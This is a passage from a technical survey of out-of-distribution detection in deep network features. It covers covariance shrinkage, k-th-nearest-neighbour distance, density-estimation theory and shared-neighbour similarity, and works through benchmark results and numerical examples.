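where tr Ĉ / d is the average eigenvalue and α lies between 0 and 1. The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue moves a fraction α of the way to the average. If the average is 1 and α is 0.1, an eigenvalue of 0 becomes 0.1, so the matrix has an inverse again. What shrinkage discards is part of the contrast between wide and narrow directions, and at α = 1 only Euclidean distance remains. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α by a formula that minimises the expected squared error of the matrix, as *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) explains. Maciejewski and colleagues did not test shrinkage. In their simulation the true covariance was the identity matrix itself, so shrinkage should have prevented most of the collapse.

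The clearest test of shrinkage is in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2023). The study trained the language model RoBERTa to sort users' requests by purpose from only five examples per class, and used its 768 features to detect requests of an unknown kind. On one dataset, the same network gave an AUROC of 85.0% with a covariance matrix estimated from the 60 available examples, and 98.9% with one estimated from about 30,000. The activations therefore already contained the information needed for detection, and the lower score came from the poor covariance estimate.

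Practitioners rarely have 30,000 examples, but shrinkage with α fixed at 0.1 recovered much of the loss. On three datasets AUROC rose from 85.1% to 94.4%, from 76.6% to 90.2% and from 71.4% to 94.9%. A diagonal matrix did almost as well on all three, so correlations estimated from so few examples contributed little. On a fourth dataset, with 150 classes and therefore 750 examples, shrinkage added only half a point to 94.3%. That dataset had almost exactly as many examples as features, but performance did not collapse as it had in the simulation, presumably because the unknown requests lay much further from the familiar ones.

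Shrinkage is now a routine part of such detectors. *MM++* (2026) applies the Ledoit–Wolf version to a shared covariance at several layers. However, *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that shrinkage has a limited effect on a Mahalanobis detector for pretrained image networks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a failure that shrinkage cannot repair, in which the useful signal lies in high-variance directions. If a direction has variance 1,000 and the average variance is 1, shrinkage with α = 0.1 lowers the direction's variance only to about 900, and a shift along it remains almost undetectable.

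**Dropping the narrow directions** is a more drastic option. *ReMaD* (2026) computes Mahalanobis distance using only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, on the grounds that the rest are mostly noise that inversion would magnify. This discards any OOD signal in the narrow directions, where a small shift is easiest to detect if the variances are accurate. Evidence on whether reducing dimensions helps is mixed. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features* found that removing up to 90% of dimensions kept 99.5% of the information and improved detection. Szyc found that shortening activation vectors severely hurt many detectors, and recommended it only for those based on the local outlier factor.

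## Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in deep features

All of these remedies still depend on a covariance matrix, but a nearest-neighbour detector has no such matrix to invert. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, made this old idea a standard detector for image networks. They found that it performs poorly on the raw activations of an ordinary classifier, and much of their paper covers how to prepare them.

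### The algorithm

The detector works in four steps:

1. Pass every training image through the network and read the activation vector φ(x) at the last layer before the output. Divide it by its length, z = φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖, and store z in the reference set.
2. Compute z* for a new input in the same way.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance from z* to every stored vector and take the k-th smallest, r_k(z*).
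4. Flag the input if r_k(z*) is above a threshold, set in the usual way from in-distribution data alone.

The classes can have any shape, which matters because Sun and colleagues ran a standard test of multivariate normality on their activations and every class failed it at the 5% level. (With thousands of examples, such a test also rejects small and harmless departures from a Gaussian, so failing it doesn't mean that Mahalanobis distance must do badly.)

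The method assumes that the stored vectors nearest in Euclidean distance are the right ones to compare with a new input. Normalisation removes differences in length but not correlations, so variation along high-variance directions can still hide a shift along a low-variance one, as in the earlier example with correlation 0.5. A large reference set mostly fixes this when there is only one high-variance direction, but when there are dozens, few stored vectors will be close to a new input along all of them.

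### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used an 18-layer ResNet with 512 features, k = 50 and five OOD collections. With ordinary training, the average FPR95 was 29.2% for neighbour distance and 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance was better on three of the five collections, including SVHN (9.2% against 28.0%). Its average was worse because it accepted 83.5% of the scene photographs in Places365, compared with 47.8% for neighbour distance.

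Both approaches did better after supervised contrastive training, which pulls activation vectors of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. Neighbour distance then had an average FPR95 of 11.1%, compared with 16.5% for SSD+, a Mahalanobis detector for contrastively trained networks. With CIFAR-100 as a near OOD set, neighbour distance had 38.8% and SSD+ had 45.5%. The local outlier factor, the most consistent measure in the Wrocław tests, did worse on the original five collections, at 40.1%.

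The best-known result is on ImageNet, using a contrastively trained ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, k = 1,000 and four OOD datasets. FPR95 was 63.24% for SSD+ and 38.47% for k-th-neighbour distance. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to ImageNet's many classes and complex data, which make the Gaussian assumption less plausible.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) later found a much smaller gap in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which also tested both kinds of detector on a ResNet-50. Their neighbour-distance results are within about two points of the earlier ones on every collection, so the networks were probably very similar, but their Mahalanobis results are far better. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

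| OOD images | SSD+, Sun and colleagues | Neighbour distance, Sun and colleagues | SSD, Liu and colleagues | Neighbour distance, Liu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist (nature photographs) | 57.2 | 30.2 | 36.3 | 30.4 |
| SUN (scenes) | 78.2 | 49.0 | 56.4 | 51.1 |
| Places (scenes) | 81.2 | 59.2 | 65.5 | 60.7 |
| Textures | 36.4 | 15.6 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| Average | 63.2 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 39.5 |

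The gap is about three points here, and on textures the Mahalanobis detector wins. The two versions of SSD may differ in how many Gaussians they fit. Sun and colleagues describe one for each class, while *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) describes a single one for all the data. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the 2,048 features, so a separate covariance matrix for each class would have no inverse. A single matrix uses all 1.28 million images. If that is the explanation, much of the 24.77-point gap comes from the shortage of examples that the Wrocław group studied, not from a general advantage of neighbours over Mahalanobis distance.

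Contrastive training also affects how neighbour distance compares with simpler detectors. One of these is the energy score, which measures classifier confidence as the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class outputs. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 54.7% for neighbour distance and 58.4% for the energy score. Neighbour distance led only because of the texture images, of which it accepted 10.9% and the energy score accepted 53.7%. The energy score did better on the other three collections and had the higher average AUROC.

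Results on vision transformers conflict. Sun and colleagues found that neighbour distance outperformed Mahalanobis distance on all four collections with the ViT-B/16 transformer, with an average FPR95 of 38.0% against 63.2%. Park and colleagues used the same architecture, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and found the reverse, 54.5% against 39.3% over five collections. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, compared five networks and found that neighbour distance had an AUROC between 73.0% and 83.6% on four of them, but only 44.8%, worse than guessing, on ViT-B/16.

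### Normalisation, k and the reference set

Normalisation had by far the largest effect of any choice that Sun and colleagues tested. On the contrastive ImageNet network, it lowered FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points. Without normalisation, the detector must have accepted about 99% of OOD inputs, whereas random scores would accept 95%.

This happens because familiar inputs tend to have longer activation vectors than OOD inputs, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, if a stored vector has length 10, a familiar input with length 10 and a cosine of 0.5 to the stored vector is at a distance of √(100 + 100 − 100) = 10. An OOD input with length 5 and a cosine of 0.4 is at √(100 + 25 − 40) ≈ 9.2, so it looks closer. After normalisation, the distances are 1.00 and 1.10, so the familiar input is closer. Vector length does help distinguish familiar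 inputs from OOD ones, but Euclidean distance without normalisation can make the longer, familiar vectors look more OOD.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with detectors based on principal components in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. These detectors subtract the mean of the familiar data from every new vector, which gives misleading results when OOD vectors have very different lengths.

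Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000. The best was 1,000 with all of ImageNet's training images and 10 with a random 1% of them, which is about the same share of the reference set in both cases. Since no class has more than 1,300 images, the thousandth neighbour of a familiar input lies near the far edge of its class or outside it. With k = 1,000, the score is therefore closer to a distance from a whole class than to a measure of the immediate neighbourhood. Averaging the distances to the k nearest vectors worked about as well as using the k-th distance alone.

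Cutting the reference set to 1%, or about 13 images per class, raised FPR95 only slightly, from 38.5% to 39.2%. More varied data need a larger set. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) used neighbour distances to find unknown objects in driving scenes, where each small region of an image has its own activation vector. Performance was still improving when the reference set reached a million vectors.

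Contrastive training lowered FPR95 from 29.2% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.7% to 38.5% on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues suggest that it makes classes more compact and easier to tell apart. But the contrastive CIFAR-10 network trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

Another of their improvements has not replicated as well. In their tests, clipping unusually high activations reduced FPR95 on ImageNet from 38.5% to 26.5%. Liu and colleagues tried the same combination and got 39.1%, almost the same as their result without clipping.

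### Memory and search time

A Mahalanobis detector for ImageNet with a shared covariance stores one matrix and a thousand class means, about 25 MB. A neighbour detector stores 1,281,167 vectors of 2,048 features, which take 10.5 GB at four bytes per number. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports about 20 GiB, consistent with eight bytes per number. It also reports a search time of 8.26 milliseconds per image on one graphics card. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) points out that the reference set never reduces to a fixed-size summary, so updating it typically means maintaining a search index.

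Time was less of a problem in Sun and colleagues' tests. Processing one image took 10.5 milliseconds in total with the full reference set, compared with 7.0 for the energy score and 28.3 for SSD+. With 1% of the reference set, it took 7.0 milliseconds, the same as the energy score, so the search added no measurable time. Memory use falls in proportion to the size of the set, to about 105 MB. For object photographs like ImageNet's, subsampling removes most of the memory use and search time with little loss in detection performance.

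### Neighbour distance as a density estimate

Neighbour distance has a direct link to probability density. If the k-th neighbour is close, many familiar examples fit into a small space, so the density there is high. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation*, study the estimator

f̂(x) = (k − 1) / (N · V),

where N is the number of stored vectors and V the volume of the ball around x that just reaches the k-th neighbour. In d dimensions that volume is proportional to r_k(x)^d. With k and N fixed, a larger neighbour distance always means a lower estimated density, so a threshold on distance is also a threshold on estimated density.

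Normalised vectors of m features lie on the surface of a sphere, which lowers the exponent to m − 1. Sun and colleagues proved that their detector makes the same decisions as the optimal Bayesian rule applied to the estimated densities. The proof assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where familiar data are rare, but real OOD inputs, such as photographs of one unfamiliar species, tend to cluster.

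Distance concentration also weakens this estimate in high dimensions, where large differences in density produce only tiny differences in neighbour distance. In d dimensions, halving the density multiplies the distance by 2^(1/d), which is an increase of 41% in two dimensions, 1.7% in 40 and 0.03% in 2,047.

Zhao and Lai's error bound gives another view of the problem. For a density that changes gradually and stays above some minimum on a bounded region, the expected total error is at most a constant times

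(k/N)^(1/d) + k^(−1/2).

The first term is bias, which arises because the ball must be wide enough to contain k points and the density varies inside it. The second is random variation from using only k neighbours. With k = 1,000 and ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the variation term is 0.03 in any number of dimensions, while the bias term is 0.03 in two dimensions, 0.49 in ten and 0.84 in 40. At a fixed k, halving the bias term takes four times as many images in two dimensions and about a trillion times as many in 40.

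The relevant d is the number of dimensions the data occupy locally, which can be far smaller than the number of features. *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection* (Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo, 2019) calls this the intrinsic dimension. A related measure, effective dimension, counts directions of variance over the whole data set. A curve that winds through fifty directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have an effective dimension of nearly 50. But when the familiar data form a single Gaussian cloud, a high effective dimension means that many directions contribute to every neighbour distance.

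A detector can work without accurate densities. Gu and colleagues proved that, at the sampled points, the measured neighbour distance approaches its true value at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so the scores are stable. However, more dimensions reduce the contrast between scores and make them less reliable as estimates of density. Zhao and Lai add that the density estimate is especially poor in the tails of a distribution, where familiar data are sparse and many OOD inputs lie. The estimated density falls too slowly with distance there, but inputs farther from all the stored data still have larger neighbour distances.

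Experiments are mixed on whether k-th-neighbour distance works less well as the number of features grows. Gu and colleagues tested ordinary data sets without a neural network. On three of the four with at least 500 features, the local outlier factor had an AUROC 9 to 13 points higher than k-th-neighbour distance, and on the fourth they were about level. With about 30 features, k-th-neighbour distance was better. Sun and colleagues, however, found that k-th-neighbour distance did better than the local outlier factor on 512 contrastively trained features. This may be because contrastive training gives the classes similar densities, which leaves the local outlier factor little to correct.

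Galesso and colleagues varied the number of features by retraining two networks that use 384 by default. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, detected unknown objects better with fewer features, while the other, a vision transformer, did best with 384.

### Adding the classifier's confidence

Park and colleagues' Nearest Neighbor Guidance addresses OOD inputs that lie in the gaps between familiar classes. Neighbour distance often misses these because stored vectors are close by on several sides. A classifier tends to be unsure there, but it can be wrongly confident about inputs far from all the training data. The method multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

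S(x) = s(x) · (1/k) Σᵢ sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z).

Here s(x) is the energy score of the new input, sᵢ is that of a stored example, and the sum runs over the k stored examples with the largest values of sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z). A high S(x) means the input is familiar. To score high, an input must be classified confidently, and its feature vector must point in a similar direction to those of stored examples that the network also classified confidently. The tests used 1% of the training images and k = 10. The table gives the average FPR95 in per cent over five OOD collections, with ImageNet as the familiar data.

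| Network | Neighbour distance | Mahalanobis | Energy score | Nearest Neighbor Guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 42.7 | 44.6 | 40.0 | 27.8 |
| MobileNet | 74.2 | 64.9 | 88.7 | 65.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.5 | 39.3 | 38.4 | 34.2 |
| RegNet | 31.3 | 32.2 | 24.7 | 16.5 |

Most of the gain on the ResNet-50 comes from weighting the stored examples. Without the factor s(x), the sum reaches 30.3%. Multiplying the energy score by ordinary neighbour similarity gives 33.5%. Park and colleagues think the weights steer the search away from unrepresentative training images.

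The method needs a good classifier. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 64.6%, only slightly better than the energy score's 66.3%. It can also make detection worse where plain neighbour distance already works well. In Liu and colleagues' tests, FPR95 on textures rose from 15.6% with plain neighbour distance to 24.7% with the method.

### Clipping extreme stored values

Liu and colleagues' Feature Bank Enhancement changes only the stored training features, not those of new inputs. Some training images produce extreme activations, and an OOD input near one of those stored vectors appears in-distribution. For each feature j, the method computes the mean μⱼ of the stored values and a cut-off dⱼ, a chosen percentile of their absolute deviations from that mean. It then replaces any stored value outside [μⱼ − dⱼ, μⱼ + dⱼ] with the nearer endpoint.

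Clipping extreme feature values at a chosen percentile lowered FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65 points when used with plain neighbour distance. With Nearest Neighbor Guidance, it lowered average FPR95 from 27.9% to 25.3% over five ImageNet collections and from 9.6% to 8.7% on CIFAR-10. On textures, however, the combined method had an FPR95 of 20.4%, worse than plain neighbour distance. The percentile needs tuning, because a low one discards useful variation and one near 100 leaves the extreme values in place. Clipping added under five seconds to a neighbour-distance run of about 258 seconds.

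Clipping treats each feature separately, so it cannot find a vector whose values are individually normal but unusual in combination, like the point (2, −2) in the two-feature example. Liu and colleagues' supporting simulation also draws each feature independently.

### Collecting suspicious inputs during use

A fixed reference set contains no information about the OOD inputs that a system meets in use. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second set, of suspicious inputs, which changes as new inputs arrive. The first set, of familiar inputs, contains the crops of training images that the network classified most confidently. The second starts with training crops that the network classified with little confidence. For each new input, the detector finds the cosine similarity to the k-th closest familiar vector, and inputs with the lowest similarities enter the second set.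 Once that set is full, a new input replaces the least suspicious member only if it is more suspicious. The final score is the input's similarity to the k-th closest familiar vector minus its similarity to the fifth-closest suspicious vector.

Yang and colleagues used the OpenOOD benchmark, which separates near from far OOD inputs. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet.

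| Familiar data | Near, neighbour distance | Near, *OODD* | Far, neighbour distance | Far, *OODD* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2 | 57.0 | 53.7 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | 60.2 | 53.7 | 27.3 | 20.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | 70.9 | 71.4 | 34.1 | 27.6 |

Far OOD detection improves on all four data sets, but near OOD detection gets slightly worse on two. The second set depends on the original similarity score to pick out OOD inputs, and near OOD inputs overlap with familiar ones on that score. Near OOD inputs are hard for both methods on ImageNet-1K, where each accepts about 71%. (iNaturalist, which Liu and colleagues treat as near OOD, counts as far in this benchmark, so their gain there may not carry over to harder near sets.)

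The comparison favours *OODD* because it learns from unlabelled test inputs, which plain neighbour distance does not use. Its benefit depends on the test inputs including enough similar OOD examples. Yang and colleagues also found that detection declines when the second set is very large, because it fills up with familiar inputs. The method still helped when the type of OOD input changed. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and OOD inputs that switched from textures to scenes to house numbers, the second set reduced average FPR95 from 55.3% to 35.9%.

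It was also faster, taking 10 seconds on ImageNet-200 compared with 30 for the standard neighbour detector. Yang and colleagues attribute this to computing cosine similarities in one matrix multiplication. For normalised vectors, cosine similarity ranks neighbours in the same order as Euclidean distance.

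## Shared-neighbour similarity in high-dimensional clustered data

Distance concentration makes neighbour distances hard to tell apart, but it can leave their order intact. Shared-neighbour similarity uses only this order, treating two points as similar if they have many nearest neighbours in common, however far away those neighbours are. On artificial clusters with up to 640 features, it identified cluster members better than ordinary distance did. But it has a serious weakness as an OOD score, and researchers have hardly tested it on neural activations.

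### Counting common neighbours

The calculation starts from a primary distance, such as Euclidean or cosine distance, and a list length s. With NN(x) for the set of the s reference points closest to x,

sim(x, y) = |NN(x) ∩ NN(y)| / s.

If s is 50 and the two lists share 20 points, the similarity is 0.4. R. A. Jarvis and E. A. Patrick introduced the idea in 1973, in *Clustering Using a Similarity Measure Based on Shared Near Neighbors*, to find clusters that are not round, as Flexer and Schnitzer (2013) explain in *Can Shared Nearest Neighbors Reduce Hubness in High-Dimensional Spaces?* The usual abbreviation is SNN, but *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng, 2023) uses SNN in its survey of outlier scores for "sampled nearest neighbour", the distance to the closest point in a fixed random sample.

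Later clustering methods adopted the measure because it supposedly coped well with many dimensions, but nobody had tested this systematically before Houle, Kriegel and colleagues (2010), in *Can Shared-Neighbor Distances Defeat the Curse of Dimensionality?* They give three ways to turn the similarity into a distance:

- 1 − sim(x, y)
- arccos sim(x, y)
- −ln sim(x, y)

A shared-neighbour similarity s can be converted to a distance as 1 − s, arccos s or −ln s. A similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.11 respectively, and a similarity of 0.1 becomes 0.90, 1.47 and 2.30. If two points share no neighbours, the logarithm gives an infinite distance. All three conversions rank pairs of points in the same order, so the choice doesn't affect which points count as closest.

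The choice of version can matter for search indexes that rely on the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Houle and colleagues state that only the arccosine version obeys it. But the first version also obeys it when the lists have equal length, because it equals the number of points that appear in exactly one of the two lists, divided by 2s, and such counts always obey the rule.

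### Relevant, irrelevant and redundant features

Houle and colleagues separate three difficulties that people often group together as the "curse of dimensionality": distance concentration, irrelevant features (which carry no information about which cluster a point belongs to), and redundant features (which correlate with other features).

To study these separately, they generated six series of artificial data sets, using 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 features. Most data sets had 10,000 points in 100 clusters of about 100 points each. In a relevant feature, each cluster's values followed a normal distribution with its own mean and a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.8. In an irrelevant feature, values were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

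| Series | Features that help to identify a cluster |
| --- | --- |
| All-Relevant | All of them |
| 10-Relevant | The first 10 |
| Half-Relevant | A random half, chosen separately for each cluster |
| Cyc-Relevant | Each feature for exactly one cluster (1,000 points, 10 clusters) |
| All-Dependent | As All-Relevant, with added correlation |
| 10-Dependent | As 10-Relevant, with added correlation |

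The correlated series came from the uncorrelated ones. If Yᵢ is the i-th feature of the original data, the new feature is

Xᵢ = Yᵢ for i ≤ 10, and Xᵢ = ½ (Xᵢ₋₁₀ + Yᵢ) for i > 10.

Each feature after the tenth is the average of a new value and the feature ten places earlier. Houle and colleagues based this rule on an example in which Beyer and colleagues had shown that distances concentrate despite correlation between features.

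They used every point as a query and ranked all the others by distance from it. AUROC here is the probability that a random member of the query's own cluster ranks closer than a random point from another cluster, so it measures how well a distance recovers clusters, not how well it detects OOD inputs. The primary distances were Euclidean, Manhattan (the sum of absolute differences), two fractional variants of these, and the angle between vectors. For each one, they compared the original ranking with the ranking by shared neighbours.

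Distances concentrated in the artificial data, but ranking quality varied widely. Shared-neighbour similarity gave excellent rankings for most values of s with 640 relevant features, but average AUROC stayed below 60% when only 10 of 640 features were relevant.

A rough calculation shows why the relevance of features matters more than their number. If the clusters' means and standard deviations are uniformly distributed over their permitted ranges, ten relevant features make the squared distance between points in different clusters about 0.63 larger, on average, than between points in the same cluster. Squared distances within a cluster have a standard deviation of about 2.6, so the gap is about 0.24 standard deviations.

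Adding 630 irrelevant features leaves the gap unchanged but raises the standard deviation to about 5.6, so the gap is only 0.11 standard deviations. If the 630 extra features are relevant instead, the gap grows to about 40 and the standard deviation to only 21, so the gap is 1.9 standard deviations. Relevant features add signal faster than noise, as in Vandaele and colleagues' analysis. Similarly, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) note in their tutorial *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* that an outlier that deviates in every feature stands out more as features are added, and that irrelevant features can hide it.

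Activations have irrelevant features too. Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues (2024) looked for new categories with large pretrained models and found that plain neighbour distance could be inadequate because of "background features" unrelated to the categories. To address this, they scale the dimensions differently in each neighbourhood.

### What the correlated series can and cannot show

Houle and colleagues describe the results on the two correlated series as quite similar to those on the uncorrelated ones. This is encouraging, but the correlation in their data was mild. Within a cluster, after the first few steps, the averaging rule produces a correlation of 0.5 between features ten places apart and 0.25 between features twenty places apart, falling towards zero as the distance grows. Most pairs of features within a cluster are uncorrelated.

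If the original features have equal variances, the 640 correlated features have an effective dimension of about 365 within each cluster. That is about seven times the average that Raju measured for vision models on CIFAR-10. Houle and colleagues did not test data dominated by one common direction, and such a direction harms neighbour lists, as a later example shows.

### Why overlap can sharpen a ranking

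Shared neighbours improve a ranking by combining evidence from many distances. Noise in the single distance between two points can make members of the same cluster appear unrelated. Each point's neighbour list adds s further comparisons, and many of these would have to be wrong before the two lists stopped overlapping.

Suppose there are 10,000 points in 100 clusters of 100, and s is 100. Each point's neighbour list contains some random members of that point's cluster, and the rest of the list is drawn at random from the other clusters. The table gives the expected number of common neighbours under this simplified model.

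| Own-cluster members in each list | Common neighbours, same cluster | Common neighbours, different clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 25.3 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1 (pure chance) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When half the neighbours in every list are wrong, two points from the same cluster still share more than thirty times as many neighbours as two points from different clusters. With only five correct neighbours per list, which is still five times better than chance, this advantage almost disappears. This matches Houle and colleagues' result that shared neighbours can improve a ranking considerably, provided that the primary distance already separates the clusters to some degree.

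The model assumes that wrong neighbours are random. But in high dimensions some points, called hubs, appear in unusually many neighbour lists, which makes the lists of unrelated points overlap.

#### Choosing the list length

The list length s should be roughly the size of a cluster. On Half-Relevant and Cyc-Relevant, whose clusters had about 100 points, values of s around 100 gave the best results. In the same model, other lengths cause problems even if every list starts with points from the correct cluster.

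With s = 10, each list is a small sample of the cluster. If these samples are random, two points from the same cluster share no neighbours about a third of the time. With s = 1,000, each list contains the whole cluster and 900 outsiders. The similarity is then about 0.18 for two points from the same cluster and about 0.10 for two points from different clusters, compared with 1 and 0 at s = 100.

A wrong choice of s mattered less on easily separated data. On All-Relevant with many features, most values worked well. In their conference slides, Houle and colleagues still list the choice of s as an open question, along with how s should relate to the number of neighbours a user wants to retrieve.

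### Digits, objects and a less favourable test

Houle and colleagues then used four real data sets. Two described the same 2,000 handwritten digits, one with 649 features and the other with 240 averages of pixel values. The third had 5,620 digits with 64 features each. The fourth had 22,050 photographs of 205 objects, taken from different angles and in different lighting, with 641 colour and texture features each.

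Euclidean distances within a class and between classes overlapped only moderately on all four data sets. Converting them to shared-neighbour distances separated the classes very well. Setting s to the class size gave reasonable results. Larger values gave the best results, and performance fell only when s approached the size of the whole data set. The gain was minimal on the object photographs because Euclidean distance already separated the objects well. None of these features came from a neural network's activations.

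Flexer and Schnitzer later got more mixed results on six data sets of text and biological measurements, five of which had between 180 and 100,000 features. They classified each item by a vote among its five nearest neighbours, first with the original distance and then with shared-neighbour distance at s = 50. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data set | Original distance | Shared neighbours |
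| --- | --- | --- |
| dexter (text) | 80.3 | 75.0 |
| splice (biology) | 69.4 | 72.1 |
| mini-newsgroups (text) | 65.6 | 57.5 |
| dorothea (biology) | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| c1ka-twitter (text) | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| dna (biology) | 75.6 | 74.5 |

Accuracy rose on three data sets and fell on three. The original distance's performance predicted the outcome poorly, since the largest gain came on the data set where it did worst. List length explains part of the loss on dexter, which has only 300 documents. With s = 15, shared neighbours matched the original distance there.

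Flexer and Schnitzer suspect that the main problem is lost information. With s = 50, the similarity can take only 51 values, and on four of the data sets fewer than 20 of these occurred, so many candidates tie as the closest neighbour. Two alternative methods, which rescale the original distances instead of discarding them, improved accuracy on all six data sets. These results contradict the claim by Houle and colleagues that shared neighbours are more robust in all settings, although the two studies used different measures of success.

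### From a similarity to an OOD score

Shared-neighbour similarity compares two points, while a detector needs one score for each new input. A simple way to get one is to find the new input's s nearest reference points and average its similarity to them:

A(q) = (1/s) Σ sim(q, r), where the sum runs over the s reference points r in NN(q).

A low average suggests an OOD input, because its neighbours do not belong together. This construction is an illustration, not an established detector.

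As an example, eight reference points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, 11, 12, 13, and each has a list of its s = 4 nearest neighbours, counting itself as the first. Every point in the lower cluster then has the list {0, 1, 2, 3}, and every point in the upper cluster has {10, 11, 12, 13}.

- A query at 1.4 has the list {0, 1, 2, 3}. It shares all four entries with each of its neighbours, so it scores 1.0.
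- A query at 6.4 has the list {2, 3, 10, 11}. It shares two entries with each neighbour, so it scores 0.5.
- A query at 100 has the list {10, 11, 12, 13}. It shares all four entries with each neighbour, so it scores 1.0.

| Query | Position | Overlap score (low is suspicious) | Fourth-neighbour distance (high is suspicious) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | Inside a cluster | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 6.4 | Between the clusters | 0.5 | 4.6 |
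| 100 | Far from everything | 1.0 | 90 |

The overlap score detects the point between the clusters but gives the remote point the same perfect score as the familiar one. Ranks discard magnitude, so the four points nearest to 100 count as a perfectly consistent group even though the closest is 87 away. Fourth-neighbour distance orders all three points sensibly.

The score also fails to flag queries in much of the gap. Any query below 5 has the list {0, 1, 2, 3}, and any query above 8 has {10, 11, 12, 13}, so only queries between 5 and 8 score below 1.0. A query at 4.9 still scores 1.0, although it is almost two units outside the lower cluster, where neighbouring points are one unit apart.

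Details that don't change how pairs are ranked can still affect a detector that averages over pairs. If reference points did not count as their own neighbours, the queries at 1.4 and 100 would both score 0.75, while the query at 6.4 would still score 0.5. Averaging −ln sim instead of sim would make a query's score infinite if it shared no neighbours with even one of its own neighbours.

The score also needs a neighbour list for every reference point. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and s = 1,000, which is close to the size of a class, these lists take up about 5 GB in addition to the activation vectors. Computing them requires searching the whole reference set for each vector in it, but this only has to be done once.

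### Neighbour lists inherit the primary distance

Overlap between neighbour lists can correct for scattered errors in the lists, but not for systematic ones. If Euclidean distance consistently gives the wrong neighbours, two points can share all of them. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes that Euclidean neighbour lists stay the same when the activations are rotated but can change under other linear transformations. Whitening is one such transformation, so it can change the overlap.

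In a small example with two features, the first feature is a direction of large variance that has nothing to do with the clusters:

- cluster P has points at (0, 1), (10, −1), (20, −1) and (30, 1);
- cluster Q has points at (0, 9), (10, 7), (20, 7) and (30, 9).

With s = 4 and Euclidean distance, the neighbours of both (0, 1) and (0, 9) are (0, 1), (0, 9), (10, −1) and (10, 7). The two points therefore have a similarity of 1, even though they belong to different clusters. The similarity between (0, 1) and (30, 1), which belong to the same cluster, is 0. Euclidean distance already places the first pair closer together than the second, and shared-neighbour similarity exaggerates this error by giving the pairs its highest and lowest possible values.

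Within each cluster, the standard deviation is about 11.2 for the first feature and 1 for the second. Whitening with this shared covariance divides the first feature by 11.2. Every point's neighbour list then contains exactly the four members of its own cluster, so the similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters.

Whitening works less well with one covariance matrix computed from all eight points without subtracting the cluster means. The gap between the clusters then counts as ordinary variation, so whitening shrinks it, and both pairs have a similarity of 0.5. A rank-based score computed after whitening therefore also depends on the covariance estimate, and has the same problems with small reference sets.

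### Clusters of unequal spread

Ranks are most useful when some clusters are much more spread out than others. Zimek and colleagues point out that no single threshold on neighbour distance then works for every cluster. Neighbour lists, however, do not change when a cluster expands evenly, as long as the other clusters are far enough away.

Adding a third, looser cluster at 200, 210, 220 and 230 to the eight-point example shows this. A query at 214 has the same relative position in this cluster as 1.4 has in the first. Its overlap score is 1.0, but its fourth-neighbour distance is 16, more than three times that of the OOD point at 6.4. A distance threshold low enough to reject the point at 6.4 would also reject the query at 214, while the overlap score separates the two correctly.

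The local outlier factor, which the Wrocław group recommended, handles unequal spread without discarding magnitude. Muhr and colleagues give a simplified version that multiplies the query's k-th-neighbour distance by the average of 1/(k-th-neighbour distance) over the query's neighbours. The table compares all three scores on the extended example, again with each reference point counted as its own first neighbour.

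| Query | Overlap score | Fourth-neighbour distance | Simplified local outlier factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 (familiar) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| 214 (familiar, loose cluster) | 1.0 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 6.4 (between clusters) | 0.5 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 (remote) | 1.0 | 90 | 37.5 |

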